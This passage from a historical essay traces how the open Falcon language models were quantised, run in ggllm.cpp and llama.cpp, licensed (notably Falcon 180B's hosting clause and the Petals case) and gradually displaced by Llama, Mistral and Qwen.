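Falcon-40B did not have this problem, because its rows of 8,192 weights divide into exactly 32 blocks of 256. In late June, ikawrakow (2023), the developer of the K types, added a smaller block of 64 weights in *k-quants with super-block size of 64*. Falcon-7B's rows of 4,544 weights divide into exactly 71 of these. The fix confirms that the block size was the cause, although the page for *ggllm.cpp*, a version of llama.cpp for Falcon, lists only Falcon-7B's "tensor sizes" as the reason.

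The fix was awkward for Falcon users because whoever compiled the program had to choose one block size for all models. cmp-nct (2023) pointed out in *K Quant 64 support* that people would have needed one program for Falcon-7B and another for Falcon-40B. Ikawrakow agreed that this was inconvenient and suggested a separate type for each block size. In the meantime, Falcon-7B users could still run the model with the older quantisation types, with some loss of quality for a given file size.

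### From ggllm.cpp to llama.cpp

Cmp-nct had started ggllm.cpp as a fork, or separate version, of llama.cpp because the original could not run Falcon. A fork's developer can add features freely but has to copy over every later improvement to the original by hand. Cmp-nct worried about spending hours on changes that the next large update to llama.cpp might make useless.

The fork also had its own file format, GGCC, which cmp-nct adopted in place of GGML, the format llama.cpp and related programs then used. TheBloke converted TII's instruct models and several community fine-tunes to GGCC, but warned that the files would not work in llama.cpp or in two popular programs with graphical interfaces, text-generation-webui and KoboldCpp. They also did not work in LoLLMs Web UI, although it had supported Falcon in the older format. TheBloke therefore kept the old files available, and users had to check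 which format their program could read.

The fork worked well for those who managed this. Cmp-nct reports 18 to 25 tokens a second for Falcon-40B on consumer GPUs at 3 to 6 bits, and up to 54 for Falcon-7B. Speeds fell as the text grew longer, to about 16 for Falcon-40B and 38 for Falcon-7B after 1,000 tokens. Even 16 tokens a second is faster than most people read. Some of the published tests used two GPUs, but cmp-nct gives 24 tokens a second for Falcon-40B on a single RTX 4090 and 15 on an RTX 3090. The figures are the developer's own, but later tests of llama.cpp produced similar ones.

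The lead developer of llama.cpp, ggerganov (2023), added support for Falcon on 23 August 2023 by merging code he had proposed the day before. The code used GGML's successor, GGUF, which stores a model's settings and vocabulary in the same file as its weights. GGUF was the third format for Falcon that summer, and the first in which llama.cpp itself could run the model. The first attempt to convert Falcon-7B failed because the conversion script was written for Falcon-40B's arrangement of keys and values, but ggerganov fixed this the same day.

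His tests suggest that Falcon was no longer slow. On an RTX 3090 Ti, Falcon-40B at 4 bits generated 17.3 tokens a second, close to the 18.1 of Meta's smaller LLaMA 30B. Falcon-7B generated 68.5, compared with 44.7 for LLaMA 7B. Quantisation saved memory and also made generation faster, because the computer has to read nearly all the weights for each new token. On an Apple M2 Ultra, Falcon-40B generated 22.9 tokens a second at 4 bits and only 5.9 at 16 bits.

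Llama.cpp also benefited from cmp-nct's work on the tokeniser, the part of the program that splits text into tokens. Falcon's tokeniser builds longer tokens by merging shorter ones according to a list of rules. Cmp-nct had found that without those rules the program split almost every longer token wrongly, and had written code to apply them, which ggerganov used as a reference. Another contributor, klosax, found that applying the rules reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 33%.

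Once llama.cpp supported Falcon, other developers no longer had to maintain their own code to run it. On 29 September, Cebtenzzre deleted the 989-line file that Nomic AI's GPT4All program had used to run Falcon and switched the program to llama.cpp (Cebtenzzre, *backend*, 2023).

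## Falcon 180B and the decline of derivative work, September 2023 to 2026

TII released Falcon 180B and a chat version of it in September 2023. The model has four and a half times as many weights as Falcon-40B, and TII trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 A100 chips. In October, Open Future noted that it ranked first among open pretrained models on Hugging Face's leaderboard. Falcon-40B had prompted a burst of community work when it held that position, but Falcon 180B drew only a handful of fine-tunes, and work on the two older models was dwindling as well.

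### The Falcon 180B licence

For Falcon 180B, TII (2023) wrote another licence based on Apache 2.0, this time without a royalty for ordinary users. In several ways it was less restrictive for makers of derivatives than the licence of May 2023. They could set their own terms for their changes and keep their fine-tuning data private, and the definition of a derivative no longer covered models trained on Falcon's output. However, TII brought back the requirement to include a sentence crediting it in every public statement. It also restricted hosting and added an acceptable use policy listing forbidden uses.

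Hosting use means offering other people shared access to the model, or to any derivative, for inference or fine-tuning through an API, an interface that lets their programs send requests to the model. Anyone who wants to do this must write to TII for permission and accept a separate licence. Finished applications that use the model in the background are exempt.

A company that fine-tunes Falcon 180B on legal documents can sell a contract-checking program built on the result and keep all the revenue. However, it needs TII's permission to let other developers send their own prompts to the model for a fee per token. If the company publishes its weights, it must include the same restriction in its own licence, so a hosting firm could not offer them that way either. The clause that requires this mistakenly cites section 8, which covers trademarks, instead of section 9, which contains the hosting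 restrictions. The meaning is clear, but the mistake is careless in a clause that others have to turn into enforceable terms.

According to TII's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies may run Falcon 180B on their own or rented machines, use it internally and charge for applications. Cloud firms may rent out the hardware on which a customer runs a private copy. TII describes the hosting ban as covering "monetizing direct access to shared instances". The licence is broader. Its definition of hosting use does not mention money, so a free service needs permission too.

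TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) forbids uses that break the law, exploit or harm minors or other living beings, spread verifiably false information to harm others, or defame, disparage or harass people. Most of this is unremarkable, although a literal reading could rule out uses such as pest control or harsh book reviews. Makers of derivatives have to pass the policy on, and at least one publisher of a quantised copy did so by including TII's text.

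Users objected mainly to a clause that lets TII change the policy at any time. In *What are the key differences between "Falcon-180B TII license" and Apache 2.0*, wrh00 asked whether TII could in effect cancel anyone's licence by editing a web page. A participant in *Falcon 40B license vs 180B* called the arrangement "even worse than the first Falcon 40B license", because one new line could put a successful company out of business.

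The worry was reasonable. TII calls the copyright licence irrevocable but makes it subject to the other terms, and those terms put no limit on what TII may add to the policy. The policy's list still had the same four items in July 2026, but a company choosing a model in 2023 could not have known that it would.

Open Future was more concerned about the hosting clause. It accepted that rules on conduct might reduce the risks of AI, but saw this clause as a restriction on competitors, similar to one in Meta's licence for Llama 2. TII had trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon offered the model there, apparently without being held to the clause. Open Future therefore suspected that the clause was meant to protect Amazon's position. This is a guess, since the terms of the partnership were not public. Open Future also thought the clause would probably not affect researchers and amateurs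 who ran the model themselves.

### The Petals case

The clause did affect one research project, Petals, within days of the release. Petals is free software for running models too large for any one participant's computer. Each volunteer's machine holds a small part of the model and passes its intermediate results to the next machine. Falcon 180B was an obvious candidate because of its size.

One of the developers, justheuristic, asked TII in the thread *The email from the license seems unreachable* whether Petals could use the model. The project was non-commercial, but its Python interface let users run the shared model from their own programs, which could count as hosting use. The developer had tried to ask by email, as the licence requires, but messages sent from all the major email services bounced. TII did not reply in the thread.

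Petals added support for Falcon on the day TII released the 180B model. It offered Falcon-40B without restriction because of the Apache licence, but offered Falcon 180B-Chat only in its chatbot app, at about two tokens a second. It withheld the Python interface for the larger model while it waited for TII to clarify the terms. This was a sensible reading of the licence, which exempts finished applications, but it excluded researchers who wanted to fine-tune the model or study its internal states, two of the main uses of Petals.

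It is unclear whether TII ever gave permission. In August 2026 Petals' description on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, still advertised Falcon 180B at up to four tokens a second, so the two sides may have settled the matter privately. Even so, the case shows that permission rules can hinder a project for reasons that have little to do with fees. Petals had no revenue for TII to share, but partly because of a broken email address, it could not offer the model in full at launch.

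### The cost of size

Most volunteers would have struggled with Falcon 180B under any licence. At two bytes per weight it takes up 360 GB, and TII recommends at least 400 GB of memory, or about eight A100 chips with 80 GB each. At exactly 4 bits per weight it would take up 90 GB. The real files are larger. With the shared numbers for each block, the smaller 4-bit K type that TheBloke, in *Falcon 180B Chat*, used comes to 4.5 bits per weight:

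180 billion × 4.5 bits ÷ 8 = 101 GB

The 4-bit version that TheBloke recommends is 108 GB. The smallest file, a 2-bit version that TheBloke advises against for most purposes, is 74 GB and needs about 76 GB of memory, too much for three 24 GB gaming cards. Ollama, a program for running models at home, recommends 8 GB of memory for Falcon-7B, 32 GB for Falcon-40B and 192 GB for Falcon 180B.

Llama 2's largest version was much easier to run than Falcon 180B. A commenter in wrh00's thread pointed out that Llama 2's 70 billion weights took up 42 GB at 4 bits and fitted on a single 48 GB card, while Falcon 180B scored only a few percentage points higher. The commenter put Falcon's requirement at 320 GB at 4 bits, about three times the correct figure, but Falcon still needed much more memory than Llama 2. Another user considered Falcon 180B useful only for hobby projects and too demanding for those.

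A few people still fine-tuned Falcon 180B. jondurbin published airoboros-180b-2.2.1, trained on his own Airoboros data and released under TII's licence. TII had also used Airoboros, along with two other datasets, for its official chat version. Eric Hartford, who had made the uncensored Falcon models in June, congratulated jondurbin on "no small feat" in *Amazing!* (ehartford, 2023).

*Falcon-180B-Instruct-v0.1* was fine-tuned with QLoRA. Training on 10,000 examples took about 32 hours on four rented 48 GB GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. Hartford's Samantha, based on Falcon-7B, had needed only four GPU-hours, though with fewer examples and faster chips. A determined individual could therefore fine-tune Falcon 180B, but each failed attempt wasted more than a day. The model card's table of results for four standard tests still lists every entry as "Coming".

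### Why the work moved elsewhere

The new licence and size of Falcon 180B do not explain why people stopped building on the smaller models. Falcon-7B and Falcon-40B stayed under Apache 2.0, which TII could not withdraw, and they were no harder to run in 2024 than in 2023. At most, the new licence made people wary of the whole family. One user wrote that it was disappointing to see TII return to restrictive terms.

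Competition better explains the decline. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and Mistral AI released Mistral 7B in September. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) counted new fine-tunes and adapters on Hugging Face each month by the developer of the base model. Models based on Meta's Llama made up 25% in November 2023, the first month in their data, and Mistral's share reached 57% in December. Lambert and Brand argue that users of open models choose the best one available by default, so a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in adoption. A model that falls slightly behind can lose most of its community within months.

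A comparison of licences points the same way:

| Model | Licence | Later use as a base for derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Apache 2.0 | Faded |
| MPT-7B | Apache 2.0 | Faded |
| Falcon-7B and Falcon-40B | Apache 2.0 from 31 May 2023 | Faded |
| Llama 2 | Meta's own, with restrictions | Very widely used |
| Mistral 7B | Apache 2.0 | Very widely used |

Licensing does not appear to have decided which models people built on. Falcon-40B did not keep up with Llama 2, which developers adopted in large numbers even though Meta's licence has a use policy and a clause aimed at competitors. MPT-7B, which MosaicML released in May 2023, had as free a licence as Falcon-7B and did no better.

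The evidence that use of the older models declined is fairly rough. Lambert and Brand's May 2026 list of the ten most downloaded models with 7 to 9 billion weights includes versions of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B but neither Falcon-7B nor MPT-7B. Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model* (2026), an automated count, puts Falcon, BLOOM and the group of models that includes GPT-J each in under 0.1% of new AI papers by the third quarter of 2026. Because the count relies on names and "Falcon" has other meanings, the true figure for the language model may be even lower.

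Licensing may still matter. Mistral 7B, which combined an Apache 2.0 licence with high quality for its size, overtook Llama within three months. The licence may well have helped, especially with companies, but one case is not enough to separate its effect from that of the model's quality.

Poor tooling probably did lasting damage. Developers had solved most of the problems by September 2023, but derivative work did not recover. Falcon had been awkward to run during the months when it had few strong rivals that companies could use. Llama 2, by contrast, worked with much of the software that people had already written for the first LLaMA. In September, the Petals project still advised Mac owners to host only Llama-based models, because other designs ran inefficiently on Apple's chips. Developers write tools for the models that most people use, so an advantage like this grows.

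Corrected leaderboard scores may also have hurt Falcon-40B, since TII had used its first-place ranking to promote it. Falcon 180B reached the top of the same leaderboard but attracted very few fine-tuners. This is only partial evidence of how much rank mattered, because Falcon 180B was also much larger.

OpenAssistant's closure came too late to have started the decline. Willison, in *OpenAssistant is Completed*, reports that the project's founder, Yannic Kilcher, announced the end on 24 October 2023. By then OpenAssistant's main Falcon models were more than four months old. Kilcher considered the project a success because other teams had trained on its data, but he could no longer justify the effort of running the servers and moderation teams. The closure removed a capable group of volunteers, but their data remained available. LAION, the research organisation that hosts the project's website,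 links to a final dataset called oasst2, which anyone could have used to fine-tune Falcon.

### Downloads and derivative counts

The official Falcon-7B still looks popular on Hugging Face, which shows recent monthly downloads on each model's page:

| Model | Monthly downloads | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B, from TII | 371,627 | June |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 27,187 | July |
| Falcon 180B, from TII | 60 | August |
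| Quantised Falcon 180B-Chat, from TheBloke | 27 | August |
| OpenAssistant's mix-1226 | 15 | March |
| Hartford's uncensored 40B model | 8 | March |

The first figure is Hugging Face's count of requests for files, many of which come from programs, so it does not mean that hundreds of thousands of people use Falcon-7B. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that outdated automatic software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses. For example, an automatic test for vLLM, a program for serving language models, downloaded a small model called OPT-125M. Lambert and Brand add that developers may use one small model to test whether their software supports all models with the same design. Falcon-7B would be a natural choice for this.

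The base 7B model gets almost 14 times as many downloads as the instruct version, which also suggests automatic downloads. Someone who wants to chat with Falcon needs the instruct version. Fine-tuners prefer base models, but there is little sign of enough fine-tuning to explain the difference.

Longpre and colleagues correct for automatic traffic by counting at most one download per user per day, and in much of their analysis they ignore downloads of any model more than a year old. By that standard, Falcon-7B's count has been zero since the spring of 2024. Zero is too low an estimate of its users, since some people surely still run it, but the raw download count is much further off. Download counts can also understate use, because a company may download a model once, store it and serve thousands of customers. That could be true of a community fine-tune with eight downloads a month, although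 it is hard to see why a company would choose a 2023 chatbot.

A count of derivatives would be more useful, but neither study gives one for Falcon. Lambert and Brand group developers into the United States, China and Europe, which excludes Abu Dhabi, and their data begin after Falcon's busiest summer. Longpre and colleagues do not mention Falcon or TII, and the United Arab Emirates is missing from their table of leading countries by downloads.

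*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. A Falcon total taken from data of this kind would probably be far too low, because fewer than 30% of models on the site name the model they came from (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025, *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*).

Constellation Research quotes a 2026 Hugging Face report that counted derivatives of the current leaders: 151,448 for Qwen, the model family from China's Alibaba, and 82,506 for Google's models. People were adding about 200 Qwen derivatives a day. By the end of November the Qwen total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn figures. In Lambert and Brand's series, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February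 2026, while Mistral also lost its early lead. Falcon was the first of several model families that developers adopted quickly and then left for better ones.

### Later Falcon models

TII continued to release Falcon models under its own licences. The next was Falcon 2, an 11-billion-parameter model, in May 2024. Its *Terms and Conditions* (2024) again modify Apache 2.0, and its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) forbids the same four kinds of use as before. But TII seems to have dropped the hosting clause. The Falcon 2 licence has eleven sections rather than the Falcon 180B licence's twelve, and it lacks that licence's opening warning about hosted services. Falcon 3, in December 2024, and Falcon-H1, in May 2025, also came with a use policy and TII licences based on Apache 2.0.

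These models are much smaller than Falcon 180B, and most run on ordinary hardware. Outside developers have done some work with them. NVIDIA's documentation includes a recipe for fine-tuning the 7B instruct version of Falcon 3, and volunteers were still publishing quantised copies of newer Falcon models in 2026, including Falcon-H1R, which is built for step-by-step reasoning. Quantised copies are weak evidence of interest because volunteers make them for almost every new model, often with automatic scripts.

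TII's latest releases are specialised models. *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) introduced a model for the Emirati dialect of Arabic on 6 October 2026, and *Introducing Falcon ASR* (Muneer, Saraf and Gundluru, 2026) followed a day later with a speech recognition model. TII now does much of the work of adapting Falcon to particular uses, which in 2023 it had hoped outsiders would do.
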